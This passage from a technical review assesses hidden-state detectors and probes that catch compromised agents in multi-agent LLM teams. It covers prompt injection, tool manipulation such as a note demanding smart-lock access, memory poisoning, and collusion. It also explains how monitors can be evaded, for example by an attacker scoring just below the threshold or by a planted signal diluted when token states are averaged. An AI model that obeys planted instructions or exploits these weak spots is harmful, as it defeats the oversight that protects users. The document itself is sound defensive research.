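After three updates, the original reference set has a weight of 0.7³, or about 34%, and the rest comes from the team working on the current question. The score therefore starts as a distance from past normal behaviour and gradually becomes a distance from what the other agents are doing now. This probably helps, since it removes whatever is peculiar to the question, but it also requires most of the agents to be sound. Xu and colleagues found that F1 (a measure of accuracy explained below) stayed above 0.90 until attackers controlled half the team, and fell after that.

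A missed attacker also enters the average. If three of eight agents are compromised and AcMAS catches two, the third supplies one of the six remaining vectors, which makes up 5% of the next prototype. An attacker who always stays just below the threshold could pull the prototype slightly each round. Xu and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest admitting only states that the detector has classified as normal. The update rule already does this, and it doesn't help because an attacker below the threshold is classified as normal.

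For teams without rounds, the prototype stays fixed, on the grounds that patterns of reasoning remain consistent across tasks. The results of one of the paper's experiments count against this claim.

### Detectors that use the messages instead

The main alternatives treat the team as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as links. They use a separate text-embedding model to turn each agent's messages into a vector, rather than using hidden states.

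*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network on labelled attackers. The network repeatedly mixes each agent's vector with those of the agents that send it messages, then gives each agent a probability of being compromised. G-Safeguard then blocks outgoing messages from the suspected agents. After training on teams of eight agents, it worked on teams of up to 80 without retraining. In a team of 65, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious output after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%.

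Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, use only normal data. They describe each agent by its own reply, the average reply of its neighbours and the average reply of the whole team. To give the network something to contrast with normal behaviour, they create artificial attackers by adding random noise to normal vectors:

x_fake = x + α ‖x‖ e,

where e is a random direction of length one and α sets the amount of noise. Training pulls normal agents together and pushes the artificial attackers away. The anomaly score of a new agent is minus its average similarity to the agents in its team, which is close to what AcMAS's moving prototype turns into after a few rounds.

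*BlindGuard* also gives evidence for training on normal data alone. When Miao and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on poisoned memories, its AUROC was at least 0.94 if it had been trained on that attack, but between 0.60 and 0.64 if it had been trained on prompt injections. BlindGuard, which was trained on neither attack, scored between 0.73 and 0.79. To measure how much each defence reduced the attacks, the researchers flagged the three highest-scoring agents in teams where exactly three were compromised, a number an operator wouldn't know.

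AcMAS's other two competitors, PREM and TAM, are general methods for finding anomalous nodes in graphs and were not designed for language models.

### The attacks and the results

The tests cover three families of attack on five datasets:

- Prompt injection, on the commonsense questions of CSQA and the school mathematics of GSM8K. Asked whether hertz measure pitch, an agent also receives plausible passages suggesting that pitch depends on much more than frequency.
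- Tool manipulation, on InjecAgent. An agent searches for a note about a budget, and the text of the note asks it to give a friend permanent access to a smart lock.
- Memory poisoning, on PoisonRAG and HotPotQA. The records available to an agent place Groundhog Day on 15 March.

Xu and colleagues ran teams of 8 to 80 agents, of which attackers controlled up to 40%. Their main measure is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

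F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the earlier example of ten mail-agent runs, the threshold of 0.12 produced five alarms, of which four were correct. Precision and recall were both 0.8, so F1 was also 0.8. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low.

The table gives averages over the five datasets, all with gpt-oss-20b.

| Detector | F1, rounds | F1, no rounds | AUROC, rounds | AUROC, no rounds |
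| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| PREM | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| TAM | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

AcMAS flagged 4% to 7% of normal cases, depending on the dataset and how the team was arranged. G-Safeguard flagged 20% to 26% in teams that worked in rounds and 45% to 50% in teams that didn't.

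The baseline F1 without rounds in the paper's abstract doesn't match these results. The abstract compares AcMAS's 0.93 with a baseline of 0.38, but the best baseline, G-Safeguard, averages 0.43. Averaging G-Safeguard and BlindGuard gives 0.38. With rounds, the abstract uses G-Safeguard alone and gives its F1 as 0.72, though the table averages 0.71. Compared with G-Safeguard alone, AcMAS's advantage without rounds is 0.50, not the 0.55 in the abstract and on the conference page. In that page's lay summary, Xu and colleagues also present the F1 range of 0.92 to 0.95 as "accuracy", which is a different measure.

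An advantage of 0.50 is still very large, but it may not come only from the use of hidden states. With rounds, G-Safeguard ranks cases well (an AUROC of 0.92) but has an F1 of only 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, so part of its deficit may come from a badly placed threshold. Without rounds, TAM has an AUROC of 0.21, far below guessing, because it usually rated attackers as more normal than the other agents. Reversing its ranking would give 0.79, well above G-Safeguard's AUROC without rounds. The messages evidently still contained information about which agents were compromised, but the graph methods, which were designed for rounds, failed to use it.

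The scaling tests covered DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, stayed above 97% for every model and team size. This is hard to reconcile with the main results for gpt-oss-20b, where neither recall nor one minus the false positive rate is above 0.96 on any dataset. Accuracy can't exceed the larger of those two figures, so the scaling tests must have been easier in some respect.

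A false positive rate of 5% is also a bigger problem for a team than for one agent. If false alarms occur independently, a harmless round produces at least one about a third of the time with eight agents and 98% of the time with 80. A large team therefore needs a much lower rate, at which even a detector with a respectable AUROC may have low recall. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reran trained probes on unfamiliar scenarios from *NARCBench*, a test of detectors for agents that secretly cooperate. The AUROCs were 0.79 to 0.85, but recall was only 17% to 23% at a false positive rate of 1%. Even those recall figures are uncertain, because each group of scenarios had at most 36 normal cases, so a 1% rate allowed no false alarms at all. AcMAS's AUROC is much higher, but Xu and colleagues don't report its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

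### Which parts of the design matter

Xu and colleagues removed or changed one part of AcMAS at a time, using HotPotQA with rounds.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, final layer | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Middle layers (10–14) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Early layers (1–4) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| No scaling to length one | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| No prototype updates | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

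The final layer does best by a clear margin. But the comparison uses F1 rather than AUROC, so the scores depend on the threshold as well as on the information in each layer. Typical distances may well differ between layers, so a cutoff that suits the final layer could be wrong for the fourth.

In the last row, F1 falls to 0.87 without updates. Yet AcMAS scores 0.93 on the same dataset and model for teams without rounds, where it never updates the prototype. If anything, one would expect a fixed prototype to do worse for those teams, because their agents have different roles and prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a fixed prototype's inability to track how attacks evolve across rounds, but the update doesn't track attacks either, since it averages only the agents that AcMAS considers normal. More likely, normal replies change during a discussion as each agent's prompt fills with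 the others' arguments. Even this doesn't explain why a team with specialised roles should be so uniform.

Building the prototype takes little data. F1 rises steeply between 5 and 20 harmless runs and levels off at about 50, where on every dataset it is within 0.03 of its value at 100.

Detection also adds roughly 0.2% to the time the model takes to write its reply. On one A100 graphics card, saving the hidden state takes 2.3 milliseconds and computing the distance takes less than one, compared with about a second and a half for the reply.

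### Where the threshold comes from

Unlike the prototype, the threshold depends on labelled attacks. Xu and colleagues found the value with the highest F1 on their validation data, which was 0.12 for CSQA, 0.14 for GSM8K, 0.10 for InjecAgent, 0.13 for PoisonRAG and 0.11 for HotPotQA. They then used 0.12 everywhere.

The labels matter because only a narrow range of thresholds works well. At a threshold of 0.08, AcMAS flagged 12% of normal cases, and at 0.16 it missed 15% of attacks. Between 0.10 and 0.14, F1 stayed above 0.92. The tuning used the same families of attack as the tests, so the results don't show how well 0.12 would work against a new kind of attack.

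F1 depends on how common attacks are, so picking the threshold with the highest F1 is not equivalent to picking the one with the largest difference between recall and false positive rate, although Xu and colleagues say it is. In the example of ten mail-agent runs, the thresholds 0.12 and 0.15 both give a difference of 0.6, but F1 is 0.80 for the first and 0.75 for the second. If there were fifty normal runs instead of five, with scores spread in the same way, both differences would still be 0.6. At 0.12, however, the detector would raise ten false alarms and four correct ones, and F1 would drop to 0.42, while at 0.15 it would stay at 0.75. A threshold chosen on data with many attacks can therefore be too low for a team of agents that is rarely attacked.

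### Moving to a different kind of task

The paper's most informative experiment tests what happens when the agents' tasks change. Xu and colleagues built a prototype from 100 harmless runs on CSQA and used it on InjecAgent and PoisonRAG, the two datasets whose averages lie farthest from CSQA's. They then mixed in harmless runs from the new dataset, 50 at a time.

| New harmless runs added | InjecAgent: F1 | InjecAgent: false positives | PoisonRAG: F1 | PoisonRAG: false positives |
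| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.49 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.56 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.83 | 19% |
| 150 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.90 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.86 | 16% | 0.92 | 7% |
| 250 | 0.89 | 10% | 0.93 | 6% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 7% | 0.93 | 6% |

With the old prototype, AcMAS flagged every normal case in both new datasets, so it no longer distinguished attacks from normal cases. The F1 of 0.49 understates this failure. If a third of the cases are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, which gives an F1 of 0.5.

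PoisonRAG needed about 100 new runs for most of the recovery and InjecAgent 200, with further gains up to 300. The reason isn't that the new average is hard to estimate. The old runs stay in the prototype and hold it back. Suppose that normal replies in the new dataset have an average distance of 0.25 from the old prototype and 0.05 from one built on their own dataset (both numbers are invented). Because the score is linear in μ, their average distance from a mixture of 100 old and n new runs is

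(100 × 0.25 + n × 0.05) / (100 + n).

This is 0.15 for 100 new runs, 0.13 for 150 and just under 0.12 for 200, so the false alarms would continue for a long time and then subside quickly, much as they did on InjecAgent. An operator who notices the change can discard the old prototype and then needs only the 50 to 100 new runs mentioned earlier.

A change in the kind of task is easy to notice if every case suddenly raises an alarm. It is harder to notice if only one task in ten is of a new kind, because the alarm rate then rises only somewhat. The experiment used the two most distant datasets, and smaller changes may do less harm. But PoisonRAG and CSQA both consist of questions with short answers. A mail agent moves between summaries, calendar entries and drafts within an hour, and these could easily differ from each other as much as the two datasets do.

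The experiment also undermines the argument for a fixed prototype. If patterns of normal reasoning were consistent across tasks, a prototype from CSQA should have matched at least some of the normal cases in other tasks. The high scores in the main tests must therefore come from prototypes suited to the dataset. In those tests, AcMAS detects departures from normal behaviour on one particular kind of task.

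### The attacked agents had a different prompt

F1 on the two memory datasets is as high as on the others, although false records seemed likely to be hard for this method to detect. In one of the paper's examples, a retrieval agent finds a record that places J. R. R. Tolkien's birth in England instead of Bloemfontein, and reports it.

The prompts in the paper's appendix may explain why AcMAS does so well. A normal agent receives a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) telling it to answer a query and then interact with the other agents to settle the answer. An attacked agent's system prompt instead tells it to expect relevant contexts along with the query, answer from them, and then convince the other agents of its answer.

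So the two groups differ in more than the false record. One group argues for a position while the other looks for agreement, and a hidden state that summarises the whole context will probably reflect this difference. AcMAS may therefore be responding largely to the prompt, though Xu and colleagues did not test this. A test could give a normal agent the attacker's prompt with true records. If AcMAS flagged that agent too, the score would have little to do with poisoned memory.

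The problem may extend beyond memory poisoning, because Xu and colleagues modelled their scenarios on earlier work, including *G-Safeguard* by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues print nearly the same pair of prompts for memory attacks, and they also give attackers a special prompt in the other two families of attack. In their mathematics tests, the prompt tells the attacker to contradict the other agents even when they are right. In their tool tests, it tells the agent that it is an attacker. The AcMAS appendix, however, shows a separate attacker prompt only for memory poisoning, so the AcMAS tool results may not have this problem.

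In a real attack through an email or a stored note, the operator writes the system prompt, which is the same for every agent in that role. A detector that depends on the system prompt would therefore lose that signal in the attacks it is meant to catch.

### Pushing a flagged state back

AcMAS keeps a flagged agent in the team and has it rewrite its reply with the final-layer state changed to h + λ(μ − h), where h is the agent's own state and μ is an average over harmless runs. The strength λ rises linearly from 0 at a score of 0.12 to 1 at a score of 0.35, the 95th percentile of scores in the labelled attacks. On HotPotQA, the team reportedly answered 61.9% of questions exactly right under attack, compared with 62.1% without an attack, 35.5% when G-Safeguard cut off the suspects and 4.4% with no defence. But it is unclear how this change restores the correct answers. At full strength, the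 model computes its next token from μ, which is the same for every question and so can't contain Tolkien's birthplace, the fact that AcMAS supposedly restores in the paper's example. At lower strengths, part of the agent's own state remains, and so does part of the false record's influence. In addition, μ is an average of unit vectors, while h is not scaled. If h has a length of 50, a half-strength change turns it by at most about one degree and roughly halves its length. Perhaps the model falls back on its own knowledge once the false record has less influence. This could work for a fact about a famous author, but not for a meeting time that appears only in the user's mail.

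## Which layers and which tokens carry the signal?

AcMAS uses one hidden state from each reply, taken at the last token after the final layer. A 500-token reply from gpt-oss-20b produces 12,000 hidden states, one per token at each of 24 layers, and some that AcMAS doesn't use may separate good behaviour from bad more clearly. Most of the evidence about which states work better comes from probes, and it may not apply to a detector that measures distance from normal.

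### What changes from early to late layers

In the first few layers, a token's state is still mostly its embedding plus a little context. Earlier research found syntax in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones, according to *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026). By the last layers, the model must also prepare its choice of the next token.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, trained probes to distinguish clean documents from documents with a planted instruction. On their main test set, a probe at layer 7 of the 32-layer model Phi-3 3.8B had an AUROC of 0.997. They then made the clean documents harder to classify by adding the questions that the planted instructions asked, phrased as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering" what the capital of France is). The AUROC at layer 7 fell to 0.577, while layer 15 still reached 0.989 and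 layer 23 0.997. So apparently the early layer represented that the document contained a question, and the later layers represented whether the question was an instruction to the model.

Other studies found the best layer at almost any depth, so a late layer may not always be the right choice. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, trained probes to recognise agents that had followed a planted instruction. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports probes that detect whether the latest tool result contains a planted instruction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probed for more general concepts, including whether an answer is true.

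| Model | Layers | Best layer | What the probe detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 2 | Hijacked agent |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 5 | Hijacked agent |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 53 | Hijacked agent |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 2 | Planted instruction |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 18 | Planted instruction |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 38 | Planted instruction |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 24 | True answer |

In Gemma 3 12B, layer 5 was the best for detecting hijacking, but the AUROC for true answers was 0.82 at layer 6 and 0.97 at layer 24. The best layer therefore depends on what the detector is meant to catch as well as on the model.

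The exact layer number often matters less than the table suggests, because AUROC can change very little between layers. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the AUROC for a given model and concept varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the way through the model onwards. With differences this small, another sample of data could make a different layer the best. A best result at an early layer, such as layer 2, is also somewhat suspect because it may reflect the wording of the test's attacks.

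### Choosing a layer with labelled examples

Researchers usually choose layers by comparing all of them on labelled data and keeping the best. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, do this for a method they call hidden state forensics. For the output of each attention stage and each MLP stage, they compute one average feature vector for normal inputs and another for attacks. Layers rank higher when the cosine similarity between the two averages is lower. In Llama 2 7B, most layers had about as many strongly active neurons for attacks as for normal requests, but a few had far more for attacks.

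Zhou and colleagues then train a small classifier on two features of the chosen layers: how strongly their neurons respond and how many neurons respond. Its average accuracy was 97.4% for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), 92.0% for backdoors and 82.7% for hallucinations. Both the layer ranking and the classifier require labelled attacks, although the paper's title describes the method as abnormality detection.

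Comparing averages is fast, but it ignores how much the states vary around them. Two averages may be far apart at a layer where normal inputs are just as far from one another, which makes the layer a poor choice. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by training a probe at every layer and testing each on held-out examples.

Sweeping over layers can also make the results look better than they are. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports AUROC on the same test data used to pick each model's layer, and suggests that an operator use a small separate calibration set instead. Reusing test data doesn't always matter much. Sadeghi and Becker picked the probe's direction at each layer on the same held-out data they reported results for. When they instead picked it on one half of that data and tested it on the other, the best layer changed only for sentiment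 in one model.

Choosing a layer by a sweep on labelled attacks removes the main advantage of a one-class detector, which is that it needs no examples of misbehaviour. The sweep may select a layer that works for known injections but not for destructive actions or reward gaming.

### The best layer for a probe may be wrong for a distance

Suppose the mail agent's normal states vary independently in each of 2,880 directions, with a standard deviation of 1. At one layer, obeying a planted instruction shifts the state by 6 in a single direction. A probe that has learned this direction separates the shifted states from the normal ones with an AUROC above 0.9999.

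The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 2,880 directions. For normal states, the total averages 2,880 with a standard deviation of about 76. The shift adds only 6², or 36, on average, so the AUROC is about 0.63. The distance works well only at a layer where misbehaviour causes a large change relative to all the normal variation combined, and a sweep with probes doesn't measure this.

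Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that the scoring method matters. Besides training a probe, they computed a "danger direction" from the average aligned state to the average hijacked one, and scored new states by their cosine similarity to it, using the layer where the probe worked best. Averaged over the nine models, the AUROC was 0.98 for the probe and 0.87 for cosine similarity. On LLaMA3-8B, recall at a 5% false positive rate was 99% for the probe and 37% for cosine similarity. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the probe and 1.00 for cosine similarity.

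The cosine method takes its danger direction from labelled pairs of runs, though the paper describes it as unsupervised. It also doesn't measure distance from normal, so a one-class detector, which does, could do better or worse at the same layer. There is little evidence about which layers work best for detectors that measure this distance. Xu and colleagues found that the final layer worked best for AcMAS, but their threshold may have favoured that layer.

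### A fixed depth, or all layers together

An operator without labelled attacks can choose a relative depth in advance. Sadeghi and Becker used the layer 44% of the way through each of three models, then compared it with nine other depths. In every model, that layer's average AUROC across truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question was within 0.004 of the best layer's.

The middle layers are therefore a sensible default, but only for probes and only for those concepts. In Qwen3.5 9B, which both studies tested, the best layer was 16 of 32 for truthfulness but 2 for planted instructions. AcMAS uses the final layer, so it doesn't fit this rule.

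Normal data can help a little in choosing a layer. The operator can build the detector at several layers and count the alarms each one raises on a harmless kind of task that was missing from the reference set. Layers that raise many alarms are too sensitive to novelty. The test doesn't show which layers respond to misbehaviour, since a layer that hardly responds to anything would also raise few alarms.

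Combining all layers avoids the choice. Meyoyan and Del Corro train a small gate that first takes a weighted average of the tokens within each layer and then a weighted average of the layers. In both stages, vector xᵢ gets the weight

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)), where sᵢ = tanh(w · xᵢ),

and training on labelled data sets w. They compare this gate with plain pooling (a fixed average or maximum) and with a much larger attention network. The numbers are F1 scores, in percent, for detecting toxic prompts and jailbreaks in the ToxicChat dataset.

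| Model | Plain pooling | Gate | Attention network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

Training on a different safety dataset and testing the Llama model on ToxicChat lowered the scores to 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9. Learned weights therefore helped most when the training and test data came from different datasets, although even the attention network lost almost 12 points.

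For toxic prompts, the gate gave above-average weight to layers 17 to 28 of the Llama model, and for harmless ones mostly to the last two layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that the signal is distributed across layers, but part of the spread in the weights follows from the formula. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, one vector's weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times another's. With 29 vectors (the embedding and 28 layers), no layer can receive more than 21% of the weight, even if it holds all the useful information. The comparison also lacks a test of the same token weighting at the best single layer, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from using many layers.

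Normal data doesn't show which layers matter for misbehaviour, so a one-class detector can't learn layer weights from it. The detector can weight the layers equally, but it must first put their scores on the same scale. Suppose normal scores average 0.05 at layer 8 and 0.40 at layer 20, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.10. A new state scores 0.09 at layer 8 and 0.45 at layer 20. The raw increases, 0.04 and 0.05, are similar, but the first is four standard deviations and the second is only half of one.

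The operator can average these standardised scores across layers or take the largest. Averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only a few layers. Taking the largest avoids this, but a high score at any single layer can then cause a false alarm. If 24 layers were independent and each had a 1% false positive rate, 21% of normal cases would produce at least one false alarm. Real layers are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower.

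### Which moment in the agent's loop

A hidden state can reflect only the tokens up to its own position. When the mail agent finishes processing the user's instruction, it hasn't yet opened Priya's mail, so no detector could find the planted line in its hidden state.

| Position | What the state can newly reflect | What an alarm can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the user's instruction | A direct injection or a backdoor trigger | Every tool call |
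| End of a tool result | A planted instruction | The action it asks for |
| Start of a tool call | The agent's reasoning and its intention to act | The call |
| End of the call's arguments | The recipient, the amount or the file | The call, if the program waits for the detector |
| End of the final answer | The complete run | Only the delivery of the answer |

The arguments matter when a normal action and a bad one use the same tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to forward a message to Priya and an attacker substitutes another address, the start of the call may look normal, and the difference appears in the recipient.

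Zhu and colleagues tested two of these positions using the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Their "tool-input" position is where the tool's result enters the model, not where the model writes the tool's arguments. Their "function-call" position is where the model commits to using a tool. They combined 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four injection styles into 576 scenarios, and the agents followed the planted instruction in 82% to 100% of them, depending on the model. Recall is measured at a 5% false positive rate.

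| Model and score | AUROC, tool result | AUROC, tool call | Recall, tool result | Recall, tool call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B, probe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3 14B, probe | 0.99 | 0.85 | 97% | 53% |
| LLaMA3-8B, probe | 0.99 | 0.89 | 99% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, cosine | 0.87 | 0.70 | 66% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B, cosine | 0.76 | 0.59 | 51% | 32% |
| LLaMA3-8B, cosine | 0.79 | 0.90 | 37% | 70% |

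The tool result is the better position for all three probes. With cosine similarity, the order reverses for LLaMA3-8B, so the best position can also depend on the scoring method.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* covers eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The researchers placed a detection point at every agent turn, immediately after the opening marker and before the agent generates anything. A point counts as positive if the latest tool result contains an injection. They trained each probe on eight combinations of task suite, attack and system prompt, and tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59.

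The researchers also moved the probe to other positions in two of the models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The signal was strongest and most consistent near the marker. It could persist after the agent's reasoning but weakened after the tool call. Probes placed after the tool call still fitted their training data well but did worse on the new combinations.

The marker may work well partly because it is the same token every time, so differences between its states come from the context. This should also help a distance-based detector, because the normal states would vary less, but the study didn't test one.

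In both studies, detection probably works best at the tool result because of how the data are labelled. Three of the nine models in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* followed the planted instruction in every scenario, so their aligned runs presumably contained no injection. For those models, a probe could tell aligned runs from the others just by detecting the planted text. The other study labels its data by whether planted text is present. Neither result shows where best to detect the decision to obey, which the agent may not yet have made when it finishes reading the tool result.

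Detecting the planted text early is still useful. In the eight-model study, a short warning was inserted at the start of the agent's reasoning when the probe raised an alarm. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3 8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5 27B.

In the same study, Qwen3 8B processed the text of other models' runs, and a probe on its hidden states detected injections about as well as the probes on the models that had produced the runs. An operator without access to a closed agent's hidden states could therefore use a small open model to check what the agent reads. This works for planted text, which both models can process, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal the closed agent's intentions.

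### How an average hides a strange token

A detector can pool the hidden states of many tokens instead of using just one. It may average them, take the highest score of any token, or average within a window that moves along the text. It can also use learned attention to give each token its own weight.

Suppose token scores in normal mail vary independently around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. In one 100-token mail, a single token scores 5, which almost never happens in normal mail, and the other 99 average 0. The average for the whole mail is then 0.05. Averages of 100 normal tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1, so this mail is only half a standard deviation above the mean, and almost a third of normal mails of that length average at least that high.

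The maximum makes this token easy to detect, since the highest score in a normal mail is typically about 2.5. But it works badly for a weak signal spread over many tokens. If a planted line of 20 tokens raises each score by 1, the highest score in the mail is typically about 2.9, which is not unusual. The average for the whole mail rises to 0.2, two standard deviations above normal. The average for a 20-token window that exactly covers the line is 1, about 4.5 standard deviations above normal, because averages of 20 normal tokens have a standard deviation of 0.22.

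A window works best when its length matches that of the suspicious passage, but the operator can't know that length in advance. Each extra window also adds another chance of a false alarm. In longer runs, both the maximum token score and the highest window score will rise because there are more tokens.

The order of scoring and averaging also matters. A linear probe gives the same result whether it scores the average state or averages the scores of individual tokens, but Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances generally don't. If two tokens deviate from the normal mean by 5 in opposite directions, each has a large distance, but their average has a distance of zero. Scoring each token before averaging keeps those deviations from cancelling.

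### Attention pooling without labelled outliers

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem with two tokens per text. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unusual texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The tokens average to about (0, 0) in both kinds of text, so no score based on the average can distinguish them, however it measures distance.

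Their detector, AP-OOD, learns directions w along which it compares texts. For each direction, it gives token zₜ the weight

aₜ = exp(β w · zₜ) / (exp(β w · z₁) + … + exp(β w · z_n))

and computes the pooled value

p(w) = a₁(w · z₁) + … + a_n(w · z_n).

It computes the same quantity, q(w), over the tokens of all reference texts. The anomaly score, apart from a constant, is the sum of (p(w) − q(w))² over all directions.

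With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a normal text have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled value is 1.93. This equals the reference value, so the normal text scores 0. In the unusual text, both dot products are 0, so the pooled value is 0 and the score is 1.93², or about 3.7. Setting β = 0 would weight every token equally, and the score would fail to separate the two texts, as the plain average does. With enough directions, that setting reproduces the ordinary Mahalanobis distance between averages.

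Training needs only normal texts. It adjusts the directions to make the scores of normal texts small, while a penalty keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. Without this penalty, the detector could give every text a score of 0, a failure that can also occur in Deep SVDD.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles. They fitted it to 100,000 normal articles and used other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as unusual texts. The table shows averages over four datasets, with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal articles. All the detectors except AP-OOD average over the tokens first.

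| Detector | AUROC | Unusual texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.88 | 40% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.92 | 28% |
| AP-OOD | 0.99 | 5% |

The improvement was much smaller on English-to-French translation. AP-OOD's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance, and AP-OOD missed 75% of the unusual texts. All of these texts were harmless, and neither model was an agent. The experiments support using learned pooling to find unfamiliar text, but they don't test whether it detects misbehaviour or just flags more novel text.

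### When one token is enough

Using only the last token can work as well as pooling over all tokens, or better. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two with probes for truthfulness and sentiment on three models. Probes on the last token had an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.983. Taking the maximum over all tokens lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 in every case. Averaging lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised it by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, but the increases weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because a review expresses it throughout.

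The comparison is somewhat unfair to the maximum, because the researchers fitted a new probe direction for averages but, for the maximum, applied a direction learned from last tokens to every token. Their result is a reason not to fit a probe at one token position and apply it at another, and this also applies to distances. A prototype built from the ends of tool results shouldn't be used to score tokens in the middle of an email, where normal states have a different average and spread.

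An operator who averages hidden states across tokens must decide which tokens to include. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations on Llama 3.1 8B. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens belonged to the chat format and were identical in good and bad examples, so the researchers removed them to avoid diluting the average. For deception, they used only the assistant's answer because the system prompt stated whether the assistant was honest. The best pooling method and layer depended on both the behaviour and the data.

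Learned attention can also be only weakly selective. Meyoyan and Del Corro's gate bounds the attention weights, so one token among a hundred can receive at most 7% of the total. That is seven times its share in a plain average, but a single strange token would still contribute little.

### Comparing the agent with its earlier self

A distance from a fixed prototype confuses misbehaviour with an unusual task. TaskTracker, the 2024 method and toolkit of Abdelnabi and colleagues, uses the model's own earlier state as the point of comparison. It records one state after the user's instruction and another after the model has also processed outside text, then subtracts:

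Δ = h_after − h_before.

The mail agent's state doesn't split exactly into a part for the user's task and a part for the mail, but if it did, subtraction would remove the task part. A booking and a summary could then share a reference set, even if their original states were far apart. This is why the comparison might help when tasks vary.

Abdelnabi and colleagues get comparable hidden states by inserting the text into a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, then recording the state at the last token before it answers. This takes two extra passes through the model, one of them short, but the model doesn't have to generate any text. In preliminary tests on Mistral 7B, probes on single layers worked equally well without the special prompt.

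Linear probes trained on Δ were tested on documents, attacks and kinds of instruction that differed from the training data. For each of six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.99. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC peaked at 0.994 in layers 15 and 31 of 80 and fell to 0.933 by the last layer. On a harder private set with longer documents, other languages and tool use, the Phi-3 14B probe had an AUROC of 0.934, which rose to 0.989 after retraining.

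Another method trains a network to map the hidden states from before and after the model reads a text to two points, which should lie close together if the text is clean and far apart if it contains a planted instruction. For Llama 3 8B, the average distance was 0.20 for clean text and 1.30 for text with a planted instruction. In an experiment on Mixtral, the distance rose as the model processed more words of the instruction, so tracking the distance might help an operator locate the planted passage.

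TaskTracker's detectors were trained on documents labelled clean or poisoned, so they aren't one-class. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the training data as benign because the planted instructions in it were harmless, such as trivia questions. An operator could build a one-class version by collecting Δ from clean emails and measuring how far a new Δ lies from their average, but the high scores came from the labelled versions.

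Subtraction also doesn't remove the mail's own contribution, so a harmless mail in Portuguese could still produce an unusual Δ if the reference mails were all in English. A large Δ doesn't mean that the agent will obey the planted instruction either, since the learned distances were similar whether or not the model carried it out.

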